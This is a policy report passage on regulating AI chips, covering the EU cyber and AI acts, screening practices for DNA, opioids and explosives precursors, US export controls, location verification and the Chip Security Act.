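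The act sorts products by how much damage a security failure could do:

| Category | Examples among chips and related hardware | Who assesses the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Processors outside the categories below | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functions | The manufacturer, if it follows recognised standards or has a suitable certificate; otherwise an outside body |
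| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | Always an outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards and similar devices with secure elements; hardware with security boxes | An outside body, and the EU can require a certificate |

Pillsbury's *Wider Context to the CRA* (2025) gives tamper-resistant processors and smartcards as examples of the two higher categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the categories in technical detail. A product's category depends on its core functionality, according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law.

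There is some doubt about which category data-centre AI chips belong in. A modern one checks the signature on its firmware and may encrypt data in memory, which are security functions. But people buy it to multiply matrices, so Nvidia could argue that security isn't its core functionality and that it belongs in the ordinary category. A separate chip on the same board that only stores encryption keys would fit the higher categories much better. Putting an important chip in a server doesn't automatically make the whole server an important product.

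Reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and the main duties begin on December 11, 2027, according to a guide by Sorena. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar but allows a month for the final report. From December 2027, the manufacturer must also deal with weaknesses throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

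These rules resemble the car industry's approach in one respect. A manufacturer that uses another company's part must take care that the part doesn't make the product insecure, so a server builder cannot simply rely on the chip maker's word. If the manufacturer finds a weakness in the part, it must tell the part's maker.

The European Commission has added secondary rules and guidance since publishing the technical descriptions in November 2025. Rules on the outside assessors took effect in June 2026, and the first guidance followed on July 27. The first technical standards weren't due until the third quarter of 2026. Delays would matter for class I processors, because manufacturers can't self-assess against recognised standards until those standards exist.

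The act covers weaknesses in the product, not its owner's plans. A chip maker must report a firmware flaw that a criminal exploits to steal a model, but it doesn't have to report a criminal who buys 32,000 of the chips and runs them as the manual describes.

### Does Article 25(4) of the AI Act reach a chip?

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of an AI system, meaning the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI in many medical devices or in the safety controls of a water supply. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system" to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the act.

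Those words could include a chip. They contain no exception for hardware or for general-purpose parts. They exempt only suppliers that publish their work under a free and open-source licence, unless that work is a general-purpose AI model. A hospital system that analyses scans can't work without a processor, so the processor is a component in the ordinary sense. The act's recitals also mention components used for training a model, which makes it harder to argue that a training chip is excluded because it stays in the data centre.

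The way computing power is sold suggests a narrower reading. A medical software company may rent computing power from Microsoft, which bought its servers from a company that built them with Nvidia chips. The software company and Nvidia may never have dealt with each other. It would be odd if Nvidia had to sign an agreement with every such company in Europe, and the software company could get most of what it needs from Microsoft.

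Article 25(4) can probably cover a chip that runs a high-risk system, but it probably requires little of the chip maker. The provider has to make its system robust against errors, so it might reasonably want the chip's rate of silent faults, the errata list and the security updates, all of which ordinary documentation could supply. The argument for covering a chip used only in training is weaker, unless a training fault could affect the finished system in a way that the provider's own tests would miss.

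The act leaves the provider to judge whether its project is dangerous, and Article 25(4) doesn't require the chip maker to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the provider must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a high-risk system. A criminal group that intends harm won't try to comply with the act or ask Nvidia for help with the documents.

### A safety manual for training chips

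A chip maker could write assumptions of use for a data-centre chip much as it does for a car chip. Some would be fairly easy to check:

| Assumption in the manual | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|
| The chip stays within its temperature and voltage limits | The server builder by testing the machine; the compute provider from sensor records |
| Error correction in the memory is on | The compute provider, by reading the settings |
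| The firmware has the latest security updates | The compute provider, by reading the version number |
| The operator removes chips that give wrong answers and tells the maker | An auditor, by comparing repair records with the maker's |
| The training software detects most silent errors | The developer, by planting errors and counting how many the software catches |
| The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities before release | An outside evaluator |
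| The owner does not intend to cause critical harm | Nobody reliably |

The assumption about training software looks expensive, but there is a cheap way to meet much of it. Suppose a chip multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. The software chooses a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and checks whether

*C* × *r* = *A* × (*B* × *r*)

If *C* is right, the two sides agree. If *C* contains an error, they almost always differ. The check involves three multiplications of a matrix by a list, at about 2*n*² operations each, whereas the original calculation took about 2*n*³. So:

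extra arithmetic = 6*n*² ÷ 2*n*³ = 3 ÷ *n*

For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the check adds about 0.04% more arithmetic, compared with 100% for doing every calculation twice. The real overhead would be higher because the chip also has to move the numbers. Computers round their results, so the two values being compared never match exactly. The software has to ignore small differences, so it would miss equally small errors. Still, a chip maker could reasonably assume that such a check will be used, provide software for it, and state how many errors it expects to remain.

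In Europe, a carmaker needs official approval before it sells a new model, so someone has to gather the suppliers' evidence. Most developers don't need anyone's approval to train a chatbot, so a chip maker could publish a manual that nobody had to read. To use this method, a legislature would have to make particular companies responsible for the assumptions. The compute provider could be responsible for the machines, and the developer for the software and the model.

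This would work well for failures mainly because everyone involved wants to prevent them. The developer doesn't want a ruined training run and the compute provider doesn't want a broken chip, so both have a reason to tell the maker what went wrong. Faults also don't change in response to testing, so if self-tests catch 98.5% of random faults this year, they will probably catch about as many next year.

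An attacker would look for the other 1.5%. If the compute provider asked for a description of the project, the attacker could supply a convincing one about weather forecasting. He could also split the work between several accounts. A percentage measured on honest customers would be a poor guide to how many attackers the check would stop. If the attacker owned the chips, he would be the integrator, so the method would rely on him to verify that he meant no harm.

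Careless developers are a more promising case. A start-up that hasn't thought about testing its model may well test it if its compute provider asks for the results before renting it 32,000 chips. The chip maker could prompt providers to ask by putting the requirement in its manual or contracts. But if it then kept supplying a customer it knew had skipped the tests, it would find it harder to plead ignorance, so its lawyers might prefer a manual that covers only technical limits such as temperature and voltage.

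## How do sellers of other dual-use goods screen for misuse?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA, opioid painkillers and certain household chemicals already deal with customers who lie about why they are buying. Most customers have lawful purposes, but the same goods can help someone kill many people. Legislators have responded differently in each trade, and a rule for AI chips could borrow some of their methods.

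### Synthetic DNA

Scientists order DNA by typing in a sequence of letters (A, C, G and T) that stand for its chemical units, and a company makes the molecule and mails it. The customer may be developing a vaccine or seeking part of a virus. Mehta and Hopkins recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately vetting the buyer. Suppliers later founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on a common screening procedure.

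Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 companies and other organisations in the trade in 2023. Most suppliers followed roughly this routine:

1. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and checks that he or she belongs to a trusted organisation with a use for DNA.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the closest match is a dangerous one, an employee reviews the order and asks the customer about its purpose, safety arrangements or export licence.
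4. The supplier makes the DNA or refuses.

The comparison works because DNA sequences are distinctive. A stretch of 50 nucleotides has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, so an exact match with a virus is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Deciding whether a match matters is harder, because a dangerous virus can share much of its DNA with harmless relatives.

Three suppliers told Kane and Parker that screening wasn't too costly, but most of the established consortium members noticed the expense, especially the staff time spent on flagged orders. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, complains that a supplier that skips screening may win the order. His company makes synthetic DNA and screens orders, so he has a commercial interest in rules that apply to every supplier, but the complaint is plausible.

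There is less evidence that screening stops anyone. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 shipped them. No piece was dangerous by itself. Kane and Parker found that very few suppliers had a defined procedure for reporting suspicious customers to the police. Only 18 of the 56 organisations they approached took part, and 14 of those belonged to the consortium, so the study probably missed many of the less careful companies.

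On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, explains that life scientists with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with approved software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve the software and send test orders to see which ones pass screening. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

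The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Sellers wouldn't ordinarily see what customers make with these machines, so the manufacturer has to build the check into the product. The machine must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that customers might tamper with hardware on their own benches. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new machines, and that the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for older ones but doesn't require it, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could buy many DNA pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from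 different suppliers.

British and European rules differ mainly in whom they bind:

| Place | Rule in late 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of federal funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | None |
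| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, which Mehta and Hopkins expect to pass in 2027 | Every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |

The British guidance also covers makers of benchtop machines. It recommends that suppliers verify each customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

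The American policy doesn't cover privately funded work, which makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, S. 3741, that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen all their orders and customers. DNA manufacturers have asked Congress for a law of this kind. So have the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who signed the open letter in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

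Even widespread screening would leave a determined attacker a fair chance if nobody followed up refusals. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screened and each of those had a 90% chance of catching a particular order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would get through with probability

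1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

If he could simply try again elsewhere, and the attempts were independent, his chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would be

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63

If a refusal led the police to visit a buyer, he would have little chance to make a second or third attempt. So the weak reporting that Kane and Parker found may matter as much as the quality of the screening software.

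### Opioids

A seller can learn much less from an opioid order than from a DNA order, because the pills are the same whether they go to a cancer patient or a dealer. American law therefore requires distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies, to look at the pattern of orders. Each must run a system to detect suspicious orders and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under a 1971 regulation, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

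A drug distributor often sets each pharmacy a monthly limit based on its past orders and those of similar pharmacies. If a pharmacy that usually buys 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month asks for 20,000, the distributor's system should hold the order. Staff then look for an innocent explanation, such as a new hospice nearby, and for red flags. The red flags include customers who pay cash or travel a long way, a few doctors who write most of the prescriptions, and a pharmacy that buys a lot of opioids but few ordinary medicines.

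A federal appeals court confirmed in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017) that a drug distributor must report a suspicious order, and must then either refuse to ship it or investigate until the suspicion is gone. Masters's computer system flagged orders correctly, but its staff often released those orders, or reduced them to fit under the limit, without investigating or reporting them.

McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Justice Department. It paid $150 million in 2017 to settle federal claims about its reporting nationwide. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen later agreed to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years. The settlement also set up an independent clearinghouse that combines the three companies'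 data, so that a pharmacy can't hide the size of its purchases by dividing them among distributors.

Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding Cabell County pursued their own case. They claimed that the three companies had delivered more than 127 million painkillers to the county's pharmacies from 2006 to 2014, according to Bloomberg (2025). The county had about 96,000 residents, which gives:

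127,000,000 ÷ 9 years ÷ 96,000 people ≈ 147 pills per person per year

The city and county argued that this had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, such as a river or a road. A court can order whoever caused a nuisance to pay for the clean-up. The theory suits opioid cases because the plaintiffs can rely on the total supply and its effects on the county, without tracing a particular pill to a particular death.

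The distributors won at trial in 2022. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024) asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled drug could create a public nuisance. The state court declined to answer in May 2025, according to the law firm Dechert, so the Fourth Circuit decided the question itself. On October 28, 2025, it ruled that "the conditions resulting from the over-distribution of opioids can constitute a public nuisance", as quoted in Mealey's *4th Circuit Holds Opioid Claims Constitute Public Nuisance In West Virginia Case* (2025). The companies must again face claims for $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

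Two defence lawyers, Abney and Kalas, write in *The Fourth Circuit Supercharges Public Nuisance Litigation in West Virginia and Beyond* (2025) that most courts have been sceptical of such claims. According to Alexander's *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* (2025), the American Law Institute, in its summary of tort law, considers public nuisance a poor fit for harm from products. Ohio's Supreme Court rejected similar claims against pharmacy chains in December 2024 because a state product liability statute had abolished them. A distributor's risk of liability therefore depends heavily on which state's law applies.

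The West Virginia ruling would probably not help the families in the water company example much, because the opioid plaintiffs complain of years of excessive supply to one county, not a single attack. The families would also have to say how many chips count as "over-distribution", and nobody has a sensible figure for that.

It is hard to tell how much good the reporting duty has done. American doctors wrote about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2012 and about 43 in 2020, but new medical guidelines, prosecutions and lawsuits during the same period may also have reduced prescribing. Many people who were already addicted turned to heroin and illegal fentanyl, and overdose deaths kept rising for years. Tighter limits can also keep medicine from patients who need it. AmerisourceBergen's spokesperson called the distributors' position a "legal and ethical tightrope" in a statement published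 by Legal Newsline.

### Explosives precursors

Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects swimming pools, but in concentrated form it can also be used to make bombs. Such ingredients are called explosives precursors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which replaced weaker rules from 2013, divides responsibility for controlling them between sellers and national authorities. EU Reporter's *#SecurityUnion* notes that the rules apply to sales both online and in shops.

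The checks depend on the chemical and the customer:

- **Restricted chemicals, private customers.** A shop can't sell these above a set concentration (12% for hydrogen peroxide) unless the country offers licences and the customer has one. Before granting a licence, officials consider the applicant's need for the chemical, storage arrangements and criminal record.
- **Restricted chemicals, business customers.** The seller must check the buyer's identity, line of business and intended use, and keep the details for 18 months.
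- **Other listed chemicals, such as acetone.** Anyone can buy these, but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

Sellers must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours. The regulation lists warning signs, including a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Shops pay to train staff and check customers, and hobbyists have to apply for a licence, buy a weaker product or do without.

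Governments must tell the European Commission every year how many licences they issued and how many suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances sellers reported. The number of reports is a poor measure of success because it rises both when more people try to build bombs and when shop assistants become more nervous. Suppose shops make a million sales of listed chemicals a year, ten of them to bomb-makers. If staff report six of those ten and wrongly report one in a thousand of the others, the police receive about 1,006 reports, only six of them about bomb-makers. The number of reports might then double without staff reporting any more bomb-makers.

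In April 2015, shop staff near Frankfurt told the police about a man who had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide under a false name. The police found a pipe bomb in his cellar. A court convicted him of weapons and other offences but could not establish that he had planned a terrorist attack.

Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a fertiliser bomb in Oslo in 2011, avoided his supplier's suspicion by registering a farming company, which made his order for several tonnes of fertiliser look ordinary. Norwegian customs had passed his name to the security service because of a small chemical purchase from Poland, but the service did not act on it before the attack. Norway is outside the EU and the attack came before these rules, but a seller who followed today's rules might also have accepted the farm's papers.

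### How AI chips compare

The differences between these goods and AI chips limit what a legislature could copy.

| | Synthetic DNA | Opioids | Explosives precursors | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order itself reveal the danger? | Often, if the sequence resembles a known threat | No, but a series of orders may | Sometimes, from an odd combination | No |
| Is quantity a signal? | Hardly, since a tiny amount may be enough | Yes, compared with local need | Yes for households, less so for farms and factories | Of large-scale AI work, but not of harmful intent |
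| Can the buyer resell the goods? | Yes, and living cells can copy DNA | Yes, and this is the main danger | Yes | Yes, or rent them out |
| Does the seller keep contact afterwards? | No for posted DNA; new benchtop machines need authorisation for each job | Yes, through repeat orders | Rarely | Often, through updates, repairs and repeat orders, but without seeing the work |

The benchtop DNA synthesiser looks like the closest parallel to an AI chip, because both are general-purpose machines that customers run in private. The synthesiser can't make DNA without receiving the sequence, which a screener can check against a list of dangerous ones. An AI chip receives matrices to multiply, and a screener would have no list of dangerous matrices to compare them with, even if every job required approval.

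A limit on quantity would be hard to set for chips. The DEA can compare a pharmacy's orders with the number of patients nearby, and 147 pills per resident is plainly odd. But there may be no similar company to compare with one that orders 32,000 AI chips, and the largest buyers are well-known cloud companies, which are the easiest for regulators to identify. A small order can be worrying too, because a criminal who has stolen a trained model needs only a few chips to run it. Sellers can usefully look for orders that don't suit the buyer, such as 5,000 chips for a company with three employees and no data centre.

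Refusing further sales also works better for opioids than for chips. A corrupt pharmacy needs more pills next month, so a distributor that notices the problem late can still stop most of the harm. But a buyer who already has 32,000 chips can keep using them for years. Checking the buyer before the first large delivery therefore matters much more for chips, unless the maker keeps some control over the hardware.

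The opioid clearinghouse would be easier to copy. Each chip maker sees only its own sales, so a buyer that divided an order between Nvidia and AMD might look half as large to both. There are far fewer chip makers than DNA suppliers, so combining the chip makers' records of large orders would be fairly simple, though the companies would want to keep prices and customer lists from each other. The clearinghouse would miss a criminal who rented chips unless compute providers contributed their records too.

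NIST's test orders could also work for chips. A regulator could set up a fictitious company with an empty office and a vague business plan, try to buy a few thousand chips, and see whether the seller asked questions or reported the order. The result would be better evidence of the seller's care than a written policy, because Masters had a working system and its staff ignored it.

A government that required chip makers to report suspicious buyers would also need investigators to follow up the reports. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* divides the work this way for DNA, with suppliers detecting and refusing suspicious orders and the government finding out whether a bad actor placed them. A chip maker can't search a customer's premises or read its messages, so it will rarely be able to confirm a suspicion by itself. If its reports went unread, as the warning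 about Breivik effectively did, the requirement would mostly add paperwork rather than prevent misuse.

Better investigation still wouldn't catch every front company, because a start-up could tell both the chip maker and the police a convincing story about weather forecasting. Breivik's fertiliser supplier could at least have asked whether a farm of that size needed several tonnes. If a chip maker asked whether a weather model needed 32,000 chips, the start-up could answer that it planned to train a very large one, and the chip maker would have little basis for disagreeing.

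## What must chip makers already check about buyers and locations?

A chip maker can check where a start-up will put 32,000 chips more easily than why it wants them, because the start-up can invent a reason. American export rules already require chip makers to find out where their chips are going and who owns the buyer. Since November 2026, sellers have also had to ask who rents computing power from the overseas data centres they supply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these rules.

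### How a chip's speed decides whether it needs a licence

The rules classify an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so multiplying its speed by the number's length in bits gives the same result for both. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster did not adjust for number length.

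Under thresholds set in October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in the most tightly controlled category. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Makers could try to avoid the limit by selling several small chips instead of one large one, so the category also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The H100 has about 19 TPP per square millimetre.

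The classification determines which destinations need a licence, but doesn't forbid any sale by itself. The rules are strictest for Macau and a list of countries under American arms embargoes. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company based in Singapore counts as Chinese for this purpose if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A sale to an American company in Ohio that will use the chips there needs no export licence.

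### What a seller has to ask

Some destinations require a licence whether or not the seller suspects anything. Other requirements depend on what the seller knows about the buyer and the intended use. Avoiding questions doesn't protect a seller, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

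The Bureau's guidance to exporters amounts to this routine:

1. Find out who the buyer is, who owns it, where the goods will go and what they are for.
2. Look for red flags, such as a buyer whose business doesn't fit the goods, one that turns down the usual installation help, or a freight company named as the final destination.
3. Ask about each red flag until there is a satisfactory explanation.
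4. If there isn't one, refuse the sale or give the Bureau the facts and apply for a licence.

Suppose a two-year-old trading company in Penang orders 5,000 H100s. Those chips and their cooling would need roughly 7 megawatts of electricity, so the seller can ask for the data centre's address and power contract. A front company would have to forge many documents to answer. Asking about power is much better than asking what the chips will compute, because the electricity supplier can confirm the answer.

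When a foundry makes certain advanced chips for another company, it must presume that they are restricted data-centre chips unless it has an approved reason to think otherwise. The Bureau expanded foundries' duties in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and in November 2026 it removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption. Foundries should now screen their customers again, checking the location of each chip designer and that of its ultimate parent separately, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TSMC therefore has to check who designed a chip, but it still doesn't have to find out what the chip will compute for an approved designer such as Nvidia.

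### The laboratory test for H200s

One export rule already requires an independent laboratory to test AI chips before they leave the United States. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for such a sale, but now they would consider each application on its merits.

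The change covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000, so officials seem to have chosen the limits to fit products they had already decided to allow.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It picks a representative sample from each batch and checks four figures:

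- the TPP
- the memory bandwidth
- the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips
- the amount of memory in the package

It then certifies that these are at or below the figures in the licence application. So the test is designed to catch chips that exceed those figures. An H200 that ran at half speed would pass, and so would one that silently returned a wrong answer every six weeks.

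The rule that binds exporters lists no security test, although the Commerce Department's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the rule's test as verifying "performance and security". A laboratory could fully comply with the rule without trying to load altered firmware, flip a bit in memory or run a model.

Other parts of the rule relate more closely to harm. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, list remote users from eight places including China and Russia, and describe the site's physical security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without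 permission.

A laboratory cannot measure any of this. The exporter mostly has to rely on what the buyer tells it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reserves the right to check. The Bureau expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one properly.

The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and that its exports of a product to China don't exceed half the amount it has shipped to users in the United States. These conditions protect America's lead in computing power, but they don't protect, for example, a water company from an attack that uses a model trained on the permitted chips.

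### How a reply time shows where a chip is

After a chip has left the country, the seller may not know whether it stays where the licence says. GPS is little use, since the signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The most popular alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

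1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering. Because the number is new each time, an old recording won't work.
3. The landmark measures how long the signed reply took to arrive.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

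maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and gets a reply after 8 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, the chip can be at most 1,200 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre, in which light is slower.

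A reply that took 40 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 6,000 km of the landmark, so it might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network. The time the chip spends signing counts too, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

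The method gives a maximum distance, not an address. It couldn't tell Johor from Singapore, because crossing that border changes the reply time by less than a fifth of a millisecond, which is smaller than ordinary network delays. Showing that a chip in Malaysia is not in China is much easier. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, using landmarks on Google's cloud. Nvidia told Reuters that its own tool can show which country a chip is in, according to the news site Infobae.

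Location verification should also be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. However, Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are consistent only if most landmarks can run on servers that cloud companies already have. The highest total, $12.5 million, is about the price of 300 data-centre chips.

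The most obvious way to cheat is to extract the key from a chip, put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, and send the chip to Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than protection built into the hardware, but argues that they would still deter large operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That seems right for a smuggler who wants to fill a data centre, but the argument is weaker for one who needs eight chips to run a stolen model.

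A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. It would then stop responding to the landmark, as a broken chip would. Chips often break in large clusters, as they did in Meta's Llama 3 training run, so it wouldn't be suspicious if a few dozen out of 16,000 stopped responding over two months. If 5,000 stopped responding in a week, someone should visit the site.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress would require such checks for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

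In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. The original bill had allowed 180 days. There are several acceptable mechanisms, including:

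- inspectors visit the site and count the chips
- an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, regularly confirms that it still has them all
- a landmark checks their location by signal delay

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that the signal check was the cheapest of these, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited by Infobae. The article also described the check as the hardest to evade.

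The department couldn't use the text to demand a kill switch, or a function that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. If officials found that 5,000 chips had moved to Shenzhen, they could prosecute somebody but couldn't switch the chips off. The requirements also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States or to a foundry that only makes chips another company designed, so they would cover Nvidia's exports but not TSMC's work making them.

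Huizenga's text would also let the department keep a register of the location and current user of every exported chip the text covers. Designers, sellers and distributors would have to supply the information. For this debate, the register may matter more than the signal checks, because no chip maker currently has to track who is using its products years after the sale.

The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the work to require ten more staff and $12 million through 2031. It also expects very few additional people to face penalties, even though the bill is meant to stop large-scale smuggling.

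In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. Infobae reports that Foster said they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

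Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weaker evidence than Nvidia's own software. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The association's case is therefore weak if it means that the technique doesn't work, but stronger if it means that nobody has run it on millions of chips, in dozens of countries, against people trying to defeat it.

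Another objection is that the bill could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that gave the American government a way to decrypt phone calls and turned out to have a serious flaw. The comparison is a little unfair, because a chip can sign a random number without revealing the data it is processing. But software that answers outside messages gives attackers something else to probe, and it would run on many valuable machines.

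Foreign customers may also doubt the assurances. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, which Nvidia denies having. If buyers in other countries became suspicious too, some might turn to Huawei, though its chips are still behind. Huizenga's text lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

In November 2026, the bill was one of three measures on chip security that senators were considering for the defence bill, according to Infobae. It had not become law by December 3, when Senator Elizabeth Warren said she and her colleagues were working to pass such bills before the end of the year.

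### Chips that stay put and work for someone else

A location check won't detect a forbidden customer who rents chips over the internet, because the chips stay where they should be. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best AI chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, where data centres expanded to serve them.

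The Commerce Department released a rule against this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another listed country access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

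12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 modern chips 90 days, and would take 760 of them more than ten years. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting enough chips to train a very large model, but still lets it rent plenty to run a finished one. Chips in "linked" data centres count together. A company might still try to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would work well for running many copies of a model but poorly for training one.

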